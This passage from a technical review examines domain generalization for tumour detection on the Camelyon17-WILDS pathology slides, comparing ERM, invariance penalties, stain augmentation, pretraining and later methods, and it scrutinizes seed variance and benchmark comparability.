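The remaining differences are largely in colour. Koh's team cites earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between these hospitals. Differences in staining can mislead a model even when the labels are balanced. Suppose tumour makes tissue darker, and at hospital A normal patches have an average darkness of 0.3 and tumour patches 0.5. Hospital B stains more heavily, so its averages are 0.5 and 0.7. A patch with a darkness of 0.5 is then probably tumour at A and probably normal at B.

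An ordinarily trained model can handle this by learning to recognize each hospital's colours and using a cut-off of 0.4 at A and 0.6 at B. This works well at both hospitals but doesn't establish a cut-off for a third. If hospital C stains lightly, with averages of 0.1 and 0.3, a model that uses A's cut-off there will miss most of the tumours.

An invariance penalty could help by favouring a different feature, such as how much darker a patch is than normal tissue from the same hospital. That difference averages 0 for normal patches and 0.2 for tumour patches at all three hospitals. CORAL would favour this feature because its mean and spread are the same at A and B, and IRM would favour it because a single cut-off works at both.

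Siddique and colleagues built something similar into a small model, which measures colour partly against a fixed scale and partly relative to the rest of the same image. It scored 84.5% at the validation hospital and 86.8% at the test hospital. A standard convolutional network, trained on the same images for the same number of passes, scored 58.9% and 67.6%. The two models differ in many other ways, so relative colour may not explain the gap. The team tried four versions of its own model but only one of the standard network, although its four versions did about equally well. It had also used these hospitals' data in earlier work, and describes the evaluation as exploratory.

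The labels are balanced within each hospital but not within each patient. When Siddique's team set aside three patients from the training hospitals, 76% of those patients' patches were normal. A slide's tint can therefore predict the label within a hospital. If one pale slide supplies most of a hospital's tumour patches, paleness correlates with tumour at that hospital. The same correlation is unlikely to appear at the other two training hospitals, so a method that compares hospitals might detect it.

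Ordinary training can reach 98.7% accuracy on held-out patches from the three training hospitals. As with Sagawa's hair-colour networks, the loss is then small at every training hospital, which leaves GroupDRO little to rebalance and IRM little to correct, even though the model may still depend on each hospital's slide colours.

### The 2021 baselines

Koh's team trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch for five passes through the data. For ordinary training, they tried three learning rates and three strengths of a penalty on large weights, and kept the combination that did best at the validation hospital. They also used that hospital's data to decide when to stop each run.

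WILDS trained CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO with the settings chosen for ordinary training, except that it tried three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM. It left GroupDRO at its default. This gave ordinary training some advantage, because WILDS did not tune the learning rate for the other three methods. DomainBed, by contrast, tuned each method separately.

The team ran each method with ten seeds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets for the test hospital. The last two columns, in percentage points, are calculated from those figures.

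| Method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital | ERM's lead at the test hospital | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 (6.4) | – | – |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 (7.3) | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 (8.1) | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 (7.7) | 10.8 | 3.2 |

A standard deviation of 6.4 points is very large for runs that differ only in their random starting point. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of ordinary training runs will score below 64% or above 77%. A researcher who ran each method once could easily rank any of the four first.

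Averaging ten runs reduces the noise. The standard error of the difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of their variances, each divided by the number of runs. For ERM and GroupDRO it is

√((6.4² + 7.3²) / 10) ≈ 3.1 points.

With ten runs per method, a difference must be a little more than two standard errors to be distinguishable from seed noise. ERM's lead over CORAL is clearly large enough, at 3.4 standard errors. Its lead over IRM falls just short, at 1.9, and its lead over GroupDRO is only 0.6, so the results do not show which of ERM and GroupDRO is better.

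With three seeds per method, the number requested for most WILDS datasets, the standard error of the CORAL comparison would have been 5.8 points, making even that result inconclusive. Confirming a true difference as small as 1.9 points would take more than 100 seeds per method. Koh's team therefore asks anyone submitting results on this dataset to use ten seeds.

Running more seeds would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few patients. Siddique's team estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the nine patients at the test hospital. The standard network's AUROC there was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.85. Neither running more seeds nor resampling patients accounts for the further uncertainty from the choice of test hospital.

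Validation scores did not predict which method would do best at the test hospital. ERM had the lowest average at the validation hospital and the highest at the test hospital, while CORAL and IRM tied for first in validation and took the last two places in the test. The differences at the validation hospital are small enough to be noise, so the reversal may not be real, but anyone who chose a method by its validation score would have picked one of the two that did worst in the test.

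For both CORAL and IRM, the search by Koh's team selected the weakest penalty in its range, so the best value may be lower still. With a penalty of zero, both methods become ordinary training, except that they sample equally from each hospital regardless of how many patches it has. CORAL's low score is evidence against this version of CORAL, with its borrowed settings and narrow search, but weaker evidence against feature matching in general on these slides.

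### Three checks on the drop

Some of the 22.9-point difference between 93.2% and 70.3% could come from harder cases at the test hospital rather than from the change of hospital. To find out, Koh's team moved one of the test hospital's ten slides, chosen at random, into the training data and tested on the other nine. The slide held roughly 5,000 patches, which was about 6% of the original test set and less than 2% of the enlarged training set.

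Adding one slide from the test hospital to the training data raised accuracy on the nine remaining slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. The standard error of that gain is about 3.7 points, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it. Since the same network improved this much after seeing one example of the hospital's staining, at least half of the original drop comes from the shift. The result is a conservative estimate of oracle performance. Training on more slides from the test hospital would probably have raised accuracy further, but would have left too few for a reliable test. Accuracy varied widely across seeds after the slide was added, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

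The second check changed the model selection rule. The main results use the validation hospital to choose settings and stopping points. Using the in-distribution validation patches instead lowered accuracy at the test hospital from 70.3% to 65.8% and raised it at the training hospitals from 93.2% to 98.7%. This widened the gap between them from about 23 points to 33.

A separate validation hospital seems to help because it can stop training before the model fits the three training hospitals too closely. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, because the 4.5-point difference is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of runs are independent. The choice of rule also made little difference on most of the other WILDS datasets where the team compared the two.

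Some combinations of settings and seed did well at both the training hospitals and the test hospital, but the team could not reliably identify them from training or validation scores. Runs with similar accuracy at the validation hospital could have very different accuracy at the test hospital.

The third check is on the in-distribution score, which is inflated because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Two patches 32 pixels apart horizontally share two-thirds of their area. A patch in the middle of a tumour can have eight overlapping neighbours, counting diagonals, and each contains the whole central region that determines the middle patch's label. Nine in ten patches from these slides went into training, so a held-back tumour patch may have about seven of its neighbours in the training set, in which case the model has already been trained on the tissue it is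 tested on.

Koh's team recognized the problem and did not provide an in-distribution test set. They point out that no realistic user would have labels for only a random selection of a slide's patches. A more useful in-distribution score would come from new patients at the training hospitals.

Results from Siddique's team give a rough idea of that score. On the three patients it had set aside, the standard network found 65.9% of tumour patches and correctly classified 98.9% of normal ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would have been 82.4%, compared with 67.6% at the test hospital. If those patients are typical, much of the apparent gap between hospitals comes from moving from familiar slides to new patients. Three patients are too few to settle this, and Koh's team used a different network.

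### Two leaderboard tracks

Koh's team set up two tracks for this dataset on the public WILDS leaderboard. The first is for general-purpose training methods. Entrants must train from scratch and cannot use techniques aimed at colour, such as stain augmentation. In the second, they can use pretrained networks and methods designed for stains.

The split exists because either kind of help could hide what a training method contributes. If a pretrained network scored 85% when trained with a new penalty, that score alone would not show whether the penalty had any effect. For example, *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the official hospital splits but starts from the features of Phikon, a network pretrained on outside data, so it does not present its results as a standard leaderboard entry.

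The first track excludes some of the most obvious remedies. Koh's team cites earlier work in which specialized stain augmentation closed the gap between hospitals on another dataset made from the same slides, but treats Camelyon17-WILDS as a controlled test of methods that must learn from the data which differences between hospitals to ignore. Such a test is useful for shifts that nobody knows how to imitate. A pathology department choosing a tumour detector has no reason to accept the same limits, and later work on these slides passed 90% accuracy.

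Every leaderboard entry is tested on data from the same hospital. If many teams try many ideas and publish those that score well, some will do so because they suit that hospital's stain. Koh's team asks developers to make their choices using the validation hospital and to use the test hospital only for the final evaluation.

### A rerun in 2026

The original training procedure gives similar results five years later. In September 2026, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch on the three training hospitals for *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. They followed the WILDS settings for ordinary training, but ran ten passes through the data instead of five and used only in-distribution patches to choose when to stop.

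The model scored 96.6% on those patches, 78.7% at the original validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. The test hospital score is close to the 65.8% that Koh's team obtained with the same kind of selection. The validation hospital score is about six points below the original 84.9%. Koh's team stopped each run when accuracy at that hospital peaked, which raises the score there, whereas the new run treated it as an unseen hospital.

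Errors at the new hospitals tend to be missed tumours. Half the patches there show tumour, but the 2026 model assigned tumour an average probability of only 0.339. Siddique's team saw the same tendency in its standard network, which found 44.5% of tumour patches at the test hospital and 25.3% at the validation hospital while classifying more than 90% of normal patches correctly at both. Lowering the threshold would catch more tumours but would not solve the problem, because the network was also much worse at ranking tumour above normal tissue at these hospitals. Its AUROC was about 0.75 there, compared with 0.98 on new patients from the training hospitals.

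Vadlamani's team had trained the model to test a statistical method for estimating the share of tumour patches at the two new hospitals. The method combines a few labelled patches with the model's predictions for all the others. Using the uncorrected predictions sometimes gave a worse estimate than using the labelled patches alone. When the team used 100 labelled patches to correct the predictions, accounting for each patch's slide and its position on that slide, the mean squared error of the estimate was 28% lower than with the labels alone. Because the correction requires labels from the new hospitals, it is not domain generalization.

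## Why later scores on the same slides passed 90%

Ordinary training with the 2021 recipe still scores about 67% to 70% at the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital, but published scores there now reach 97%. Most of the rise comes from varying the colours of the training images and from starting with a network pretrained on other images. New training algorithms have added less on their own.

### What colour augmentation adds

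Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch on the three official training hospitals, both without augmentation and with each of eight other methods. They ran every method with 20 seeds and chose settings using the validation hospital. They used the same learning rate for every method and report that tuning it separately made no significant difference. This answers one objection to the 2021 results, which is that Koh's team had tuned the learning rate only for ordinary training.

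The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard error in brackets.

| Method | Training hospitals | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 84.7 | 60.9 (2.2) |
| CORAL | 92.3 | 62.3 (3.0) |
| IRM | 88.0 | 62.4 (3.1) |
| DANN | 86.1 | 64.5 (1.9) |
| ERM, no augmentation | 89.3 | 65.2 (2.6) |
| Mixup | 86.9 | 69.4 (2.1) |
| LISA | 91.0 | 73.6 (1.4) |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 75.3 (1.7) |
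| Stain jitter | 96.7 | 90.5 (0.9) |

Stain jitter, a form of stain augmentation, raised accuracy at the test hospital by 25.3 points, or about nine standard errors. CORAL, IRM and DANN all scored slightly below ordinary training, but variation between random seeds could explain the differences.

LISA gained 8.4 points by blending pairs of images that have the same label but come from different hospitals. RandAugment, which applies general-purpose distortions and ignores which hospital an image came from, did at least as well. Plain Mixup scored only 1.7 standard errors below LISA, so these results do not establish that LISA's pairing rule helps.

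The jitter is mild. It multiplies the amount of each dye in a pixel by a random number α and adds a random number β. The team tried strengths between 0.05 and 0.1. At a strength of 0.1, α lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and β between −0.1 and 0.1, so a dye amount of 0.50 can become anything from 0.35 to 0.65.

Tumour and normal patches differ in average colour at the training hospitals, but even this much random variation makes a fixed colour cut-off less reliable.

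### Choosing what to randomize

Gao's team calls stain jitter a targeted augmentation because it randomizes only features that differ between hospitals and do not help at new ones. The team classifies features by whether they vary between hospitals and whether they predict the label across all hospitals, including those outside the training set. For the tumour slides, this gives roughly the following:

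| | Predicts tumour at any hospital | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every hospital | signs of tumour common to all stages | orientation of the patch |
| Varies between hospitals | cell features linked to cancer stage | stain colour |

Most patients at two of the training hospitals had cancer at an earlier stage, pN1, while nearly half of those at the third had the later stage pN2. The stage reflects the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes and correlates with other features of the tumour tissue. These features vary between hospitals but are real signs of cancer. A method that removes every difference between hospitals, as CORAL and DANN try to do, could discard them.

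The method relies on researchers to decide, from their knowledge of pathology, which features are spurious. Gao's team leaves learning this from data to future work.

The team supports the approach with a theorem about linear regression. Each hospital has its own average for each of p features, of which p_robust are useful and the rest spurious. Training uses D hospitals with unlimited patients at each. The excess error is the error at new hospitals beyond that of the best possible linear model. Its size depends on what the augmentation randomizes:

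- With no augmentation, the excess error is at least K(1 − D/p) when D is less than p. K is a constant that grows with the importance of the useful features.
- If augmentation randomizes every feature that varies between hospitals, the excess error is exactly K, however many hospitals there are.
- If augmentation randomizes only the spurious features, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large enough compared with p_robust.

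The team's simulations used 5 useful and 500 spurious features. With three training hospitals, the first bound is 0.994K, so ordinary training would lose nearly all the benefit of the useful features. More patients would not help, because with so few hospitals some spurious features happen to align with the useful ones, and a model cannot tell them apart.

The guarantee for targeted augmentation does not cover Camelyon17-WILDS either, because it requires at least 29 training hospitals even with a single useful feature. The simulations show an advantage for targeted augmentation outside the proven range, but they use the same simple linear setting.

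The team used only wildlife data to test the value of preserving useful features. One augmentation cut animals out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Restricting it to backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species raised F1 at new cameras from 34.7% to 36.5%. A similar restriction for bird calls raised F1 from 33.7% to 37.8%. On the tumour slides, the team showed that randomizing stain helps, but did not measure how much the model gains from keeping stage-related features.

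### MBDG: learning the change between hospitals

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, had already reported 94.8% with a method called MBDG, which learns from the images how appearance varies. The method assumes that hospitals differ only in how they make tissue look. If x is the underlying tissue and e is the hospital, a function G(x, e) gives the image that the hospital would produce. The correct label does not depend on e, so a classifier f should give the same answer for every version of the image:

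minimize the average loss of f, subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for all x and e.

An exact match is hard to enforce in a neural network, so MBDG requires only that the average disagreement stay below a margin γ. The true G is unknown, so MBDG approximates it with MUNIT, an existing network for translating images from one style to another. MUNIT learns from the training hospitals' images to separate an image's content, such as the pattern of cells, from a code for its appearance. It can then rebuild the same content with a different appearance code.

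Training the classifier repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled patches from the training hospitals.
2. Use MUNIT to make a copy of each patch with a randomly drawn appearance code.
3. Compute the usual loss on the original patches.
4. Measure the disagreement between the predictions for each patch and its copy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match.
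5. Update the classifier to reduce the loss plus λ times the average disagreement.
6. Raise λ if the average disagreement is above γ. Otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

Suppose γ is 0.025, the value the team used for coloured digits. If the classifier typically gives a patch a 90% chance of tumour and its copy 60%, the KL divergence is about 0.23 and λ rises. If the copy gets 85%, the divergence is about 0.01 and λ falls. The penalty's strength therefore adjusts automatically during training, although the developer still has to choose γ.

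CORAL, DANN and IRM compare patients at one hospital with different patients at another. MBDG compares two images of the same tissue, so a difference in cancer stage between hospitals doesn't have to add to the penalty. This advantage depends on MUNIT changing only the appearance. If it also altered the cells, the constraint could make the classifier ignore real signs of cancer.

Robey's team reports 73.3% for ERM, 21.5 points below MBDG. MBDG's standard deviation was also much smaller, at 0.4 points against 9.9 for ERM. But the two methods used different training objectives and different images, since ERM was not trained on MUNIT's recoloured patches.

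One experiment on the slides kept the constraint but replaced MUNIT with ordinary augmentations, including colour jitter and changes in brightness and contrast. These also performed well, though MUNIT did best. Ordinary training on MUNIT's images without the constraint was reported only for the coloured digits, where ERM averaged 36.7%, ERM with the generated images 48.3%, and full MBDG 68.5%. The constraint helped on the digits, but its share of the gain on the tumour slides is unknown.

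Later scores suggest that this share could be small. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects published results, lists 93.3% for MBDG, 92.1% for ERM with targeted augmentation, 77.1% for LISA, and 94.6% for ContriMix, which combines the tissue content of one image with the stain appearance of another. Seed noise alone could produce the 1.2-point gap between MBDG and augmented ERM, since the standard error in Gao's experiment implies that single runs with stain jitter vary by about four points.

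### Fish and methods that adapt

Fish changes only the training algorithm, favouring parameters for which the gradients from different hospitals point in similar directions. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* illustrates the idea with an artificial problem in which two of four inputs are misleading. ERM's accuracy fell from 97% in training to 57% in the test, while Fish scored 93% on both.

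The gain on the tumour slides was smaller. Wizwand's *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)* lists 79.5% for Fish and 70.5% for the Fish team's run of ERM. If single runs varied as much as they did for Koh's team, this nine-point lead would be about three standard errors if each score averaged ten seeds, but 1.7 if each averaged three. Fish scored no more than 75.2% in a 2023 set of results. Fish may well help, but its gain is too small to explain scores above 90%.

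Robey's baselines were probably not new runs. The same page lists 73.3% for ERM and 60.9% for IRM among the April 2021 results, the same figures as in Robey's paper. Both teams probably took them from an early version of the WILDS baselines.

ARM scored between 84.2% and 87.2% in a 2022 comparison, depending on the version, although Robey's team had reported 62.1% for it. ARM also uses unlabelled images from the test hospital, so its scores are not directly comparable with ERM's.

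### What pretraining adds

Gao's team also fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. It scored 96.0% at the test hospital without any augmentation and 97.1% with stain jitter. Stain jitter therefore added only 1.1 points, compared with 25.3 for the DenseNet trained from scratch, so the benefits of pretraining and stain jitter overlap. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference between the DenseNet's 65.2% and CLIP's 96.0%, because CLIP is also much larger and has a different design.

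In *PhaseAT*, Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining more cleanly by keeping the network the same. They trained a DenseNet-121 on four of the five hospitals and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each hospital and averaged the results. With ordinary training, the network scored 77.9% from scratch and 90.7% when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Pretraining on images unrelated to pathology added 12.8 points, which fits Galstyan's result with a frozen, pretrained network.

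The highest score in Wizwand's first list, 95.4%, is from a self-supervised vision transformer, a network that learns features from unlabelled images. The entry does not show which images the network learned from. If they included slides from the test hospital, the result would not count as domain generalization, even though the slides were unlabelled.

### PhaseAT: changing structure instead of colour

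Sharshar's team proposed PhaseAT, a method that leaves colour almost unchanged. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave carries much of the texture and contrast, and its phase, or position, carries much of the spatial layout. PhaseAT keeps the amplitudes fixed and shifts the phases slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss. It alters only the brightness channel, then trains the model equally on the original and altered images.

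With models trained from scratch, PhaseAT averaged 85.7% over the five test hospitals, 7.8 points above ERM. Three recent methods that vary intensity, style or amplitude scored between 80.5% and 81.7%. Random phase shifts scored 81.9%, about the same as the best of those methods, so choosing the most harmful shifts added nearly four points.

The gain was much larger with less varied training data. When trained on data from just one hospital, PhaseAT raised average accuracy at the others by as much as 22 points, from 52.1% to 74.3%. With a pretrained network and four training hospitals, its lead over ERM was only 1.0 point, and it did worse than ERM at one of the five hospitals.

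The paper does not state what augmentation ERM and the rival methods received, and it does not compare PhaseAT with stain jitter. Its results are evidence that altering phase can help a network trained from scratch, but not that PhaseAT does better than varying the stain. The choice of network also matters. ERM averaged 78.5% with a ResNet-18 and 69.3% with a vision transformer, a wider gap than the one between PhaseAT and ERM.

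### MorphGen: training on one hospital

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *MorphGen*, ran most of their methods with and without augmentation. They trained on one Camelyon17 hospital at a time and averaged the scores over the five choices. Plain ERM scored 62.4%. Adding random noise and changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation, size and rotation raised its score to 85.5%.

MorphGen uses nuclear masks, which mark where the cell nuclei are and contain no stain colour. It trains the network to make each patch's features similar to those of its own mask and different from those of other patches' masks. The finished model uses only the image, so a new hospital does not need masks. MorphGen also averages the network's weights over many points in training, which tends to make the solution less sensitive to small changes.

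| Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4 | 85.5 |
| RSC, which suppresses the most influential features | 62.3 | 85.9 |
| Macenko stain normalization | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| SFL, an earlier method that uses masks | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| MorphGen | 95.4 | 95.6 |

MorphGen beats ERM by 33.0 points without augmentation and by 10.1 with it. The second comparison is fairer because MorphGen's training objective uses augmented patches, so it is unclear what the "without augmentation" version left out. A ten-point lead is still substantial, and SFL's results also suggest that masks help. However, the masks gave MorphGen information that ERM did not have, and the paper does not say whether ERM's weights were averaged as MorphGen's were.

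Scores above 90% on these slides did not carry over to other cancers. The team tested the same models on BCSS, a set of primary breast tumours, and on OCELOT, which covers six other organs. MorphGen with augmentation scored 77.4% on BCSS and 72.2% on OCELOT, compared with 71.7% and 65.6% for augmented ERM. SFL with augmentation scored slightly higher than MorphGen on BCSS, at 78.8%.

### Ordinary training across papers

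ERM's scores in the table below range from 62.4% to 97.1%. "Official" means the three training hospitals and one test hospital that WILDS specifies.

| Source | Network | Pretraining | Augmentation | Training hospitals | Test | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | none | no stain augmentation | 3 | official | 70.3 |
| Vadlamani and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | none | WILDS settings | 3 | official | 67.3 |
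| Wizwand, Fish team's run | DenseNet-121 | not listed | not listed | 3 | official | 70.5 |
| Robey and colleagues, probably an early WILDS result | DenseNet-121 | probably none | probably none for stain | 3 | official | 73.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | none | none | 3 | official | 65.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | none | RandAugment | 3 | official | 75.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | none | stain jitter | 3 | official | 90.5 |
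| Gao and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | images and captions | none | 3 | official | 96.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | images and captions | stain jitter | 3 | official | 97.1 |
| Sharshar and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | none | not stated | 4 | each hospital in turn | 77.9 |
| Sharshar and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | not stated | 4 | each hospital in turn | 90.7 |
| Khan and colleagues | not stated for ERM | not stated for ERM | none | 1 | own patches and splits | 62.4 |
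| Khan and colleagues | not stated for ERM | not stated for ERM | colour, shape and noise | 1 | own patches and splits | 85.5 |

Two other high scores for ERM need more detail before they can be compared. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* lists a July 2023 result of 90.2% for ERM without its full recipe. IRM also scored 90.2% in that set of results, so the invariance penalty gave no visible advantage there. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues report 95.6 for ERM in their comparison of 30 algorithms.

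On the official split, ERM without pretraining or known augmentation scores between 65.2% and 73.3%. Sharshar's team reached 77.9%, but this isn't evidence of a better recipe, because the team trained on four hospitals instead of three and its average includes test hospitals that are easier than the official one. Koh's team chose the official test hospital because its slides looked the most different.

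Khan's setup differs even more from the official test. The team cut its own patches, 512 pixels wide at full magnification. Each covers about 1.8 times as much tissue as an official patch and contains 28 times as many pixels. The team also made its own patient-level splits. In one place the paper describes testing on all five hospitals, and in another only on those not used for training. If the averages include the training hospital, they overstate performance at new ones. Robey's team used the WILDS code, so its figure of about 400,000 patches is probably a rounded version of the official 455,954.

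The most reliable comparisons are between runs by the same team that differ in only one component. Gao's experiments isolate the effect of stain jitter, Sharshar's isolate ImageNet pretraining, and Khan's isolate a broad set of augmentations. PhaseAT's lead over ERM is a fair test of the algorithm only if both used the same augmentation. MBDG's lead reflects the combined effect of generated images and a constraint. Comparing MorphGen's 95.4% with the original 70.3% would mix the effect of the algorithm with the effects of different patches, hospitals and training information.

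## Thirty algorithms on three pathology tasks

The Camelyon17 papers used different recipes, but in 2024 Zamanitajeddin and colleagues used the same recipe to run 30 algorithms on Camelyon17 and two other pathology tasks, with a test suite called HistoDomainBed that they built on DomainBed. On average, a network pretrained on tissue images ranked first, ordinary training (ERM) with stain augmentation second, and ERM alone 17th. But on Camelyon17, the only task whose domains are hospitals, ERM alone ranked third, 0.8 points behind the best method.

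### One recipe, 7,560 runs

Every run trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for about 30 passes through the data. The network started from ImageNet weights in every entry except SSL (self-supervised learning), which used weights that another team had learned from 19 million unlabelled tissue patches. SSL is otherwise the same as ERM. Two more of the 30 entries are also ERM with one change. StainAug adds stain augmentation, and Macenko normalizes the stain first.

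Each domain served once as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, the team drew three random combinations of settings and trained three times with each. With 30 algorithms and 14 domains across the tasks, this made 9 × 30 × 14 = 3,780 runs, which the team then repeated on smaller versions of the datasets. It selected models using a held-out 20% of the training domains' data. The team tried fewer combinations than DomainBed, which uses 20, and presents its results as initial findings that more tuning might improve.

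| Task | Patches | Domains | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 455,953 | five Dutch hospitals | tumour or normal tissue |
| MIDOG22 | 20,552 | human breast and neuroendocrine tumours; canine lung cancer, lymphoma and mast cell tumour | dividing cell or look-alike |
| HISTOPANTUM | 281,142 | colorectal, ovarian, stomach and uterine cancer | tumour or other tissue |

Pathologists count dividing cells, called mitotic figures, to judge how aggressive a tumour is. Dying cells and other structures can look very like mitotic figures, and experts often disagree about them. For the new HISTOPANTUM dataset, the team took 40 slides of each cancer type from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, and a pathologist marked the tumour regions.

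*Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) describes the domains of MIDOG22 as combinations of tumour type, species, laboratory and scanner. University Medical Center Utrecht supplied both human tumours. A veterinary university in Vienna supplied the canine lung cancer and lymphoma and scanned both on the same type of scanner. A model tested on the lymphoma has therefore already trained on slides from that laboratory and type of scanner. Only the mast cell tumours, from Berlin, come from a laboratory that supplied no other domain.

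According to *PatchGen* (2026), each organ in HISTOPANTUM defines a domain. Zamanitajeddin's team deliberately chose slides from a variety of centres, and under its split the same centre can supply both training and test slides. Both tasks mainly test whether a model copes with a new kind of tumour rather than a new hospital.

### One dataset sets the ranking

The table shows F1 scores in per cent for the main methods. The last column gives each method's rank among all 30 entries by average score on Camelyon17 and MIDOG22 alone.

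| Method | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM | Average | Rank | Rank without HISTOPANTUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 1 | 2 |
| StainAug | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| ARM | 94.5 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 85.5 | 3 | 16 (tied) |
| Macenko | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 6 | 25 |
| Mixup | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 12 | 7 (tied) |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 15 | 3 |
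| VREx | 93.8 | 74.3 | 80.4 | 82.8 | 16 | 13 |
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 17 | 5 |
| GroupDRO | 94.4 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 18 | 10 (tied) |
| MLDG | 94.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 21 | 9 |
| IRM | 94.7 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 24 | 20 (tied) |
| DANN | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 27 | 26 |

Two algorithms, IGA and SANDMask, failed to train properly on at least one task. Among the other 28, F1 varies by about 5 points on Camelyon17, 7 on MIDOG22 and 15 on HISTOPANTUM, so HISTOPANTUM affects the average most. Without it, ERM rises from 17th to 5th and ARM falls from 3rd to a tie for 16th. These ranks could also change easily, since only two points separate 3rd place from 25th.

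On Camelyon17, ERM reached 95.6% accuracy and StainAug 96.4%. StainAug's score has a reported uncertainty of 0.9 points, so even this lead may be noise. Stain jitter added 25 points in Gao's experiments, but with a network trained from scratch. Here, the pretrained network, standard augmentation and four training hospitals left little room to improve on ERM. The average score over all algorithms also differed by only 3.5 points between the easiest and hardest hospitals.

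On MIDOG22, SSL and StainAug score slightly higher than ERM, by 1.4 and 1.3 points. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), an earlier benchmark by the same group, also ranked stain augmentation first on this dataset, after 1,260 runs with 28 algorithms. But the F1 scores of its runners-up, RSC and EQRM, are identical in the two papers. The later study probably reused the runs, so the agreement does not count as a replication.

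The tumour type mattered more than the algorithm. Average F1 was 77% on mast cell tumours and 66% on neuroendocrine tumours. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues attribute the gap partly to scanners. They write that no other domain used the neuroendocrine tumours' scanner, and that the mast cell tumours shared theirs with the other canine domains. The dataset's documentation contradicts both points. A third of the breast cancer cases were scanned with the same model as the neuroendocrine tumours, and the mast cell tumours were scanned with a different model from the other canine slides. Differences in the share of dividing cells could explain part of the gap, since F1 depends on prevalence.

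### Higher scores with 3% of the data

SSL leads on HISTOPANTUM, but it had an unfair advantage because its starting weights were trained on TCGA images, and HISTOPANTUM also consists of TCGA images. The patches and labels differ, but pretraining had already exposed the network to the kinds of variation in the test data. Zamanitajeddin's team says that this is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalization.

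Camelyon17 is a cleaner test because its slides come from elsewhere. SSL scored slightly below ERM when trained on all the data, but with 1% of the patches, SSL reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for ERM. Pretraining on tissue can therefore help a lot when labels are scarce. It did not help on the reduced version of MIDOG22, where SSL had an F1 of 71.1% and ERM 72.6%.

A stranger result is that ERM scored 76.8% accuracy on HISTOPANTUM when trained on all the data but 87.1% when trained on 3% of it, which moved it from 26th place to 2nd. Adding more examples from the same slides should not normally lower accuracy by ten points.

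The smaller test set can't explain the difference. It was a random sample of 8,434 patches, and sampling at that size would shift the accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The problem also isn't specific to ERM, because 29 of the 30 algorithms were more accurate with the reduced data and only ARM was less accurate. A cause shared by all the algorithms is therefore more likely than an unlucky draw of ERM's settings.

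One possible explanation is the length of training. If training ran for about 30 passes on both versions, the network received roughly 33 times as many updates on the full version, which gave it more opportunity to learn details peculiar to the three training organs. The validation scores might not have revealed this. The full dataset has about 1,760 patches per slide, and the paper does not describe keeping each slide's patches together when splitting off the validation data. If patches from the same slide were in both sets, a model could score well in validation by recognizing the slide.

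The stain methods fit this explanation. StainAug's accuracy was nearly the same on the full data (85.9%) and the reduced data (86.4%), perhaps because varying the colours prevented the harmful learning. Camelyon17 fits it less well. It has even more patches per slide, about 9,100, but ERM did much better with all the data than with 1%. Training for too long may do more harm when the test tumour comes from a different organ. Settings that suited small datasets but not large ones could also have contributed.

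Training both versions for the same number of updates, with whole slides set aside for validation, would help separate these causes. Other researchers could make such a split because the file names in the public release, *HISTOPANTUME* (2024), identify each patch's slide. But the release may not include all the original data, since a catalogue entry for it (Zamanitajeddin, Siraj and colleagues, *HISTOPANTUME*, 2024) lists 140,569 images, half the number in the paper.

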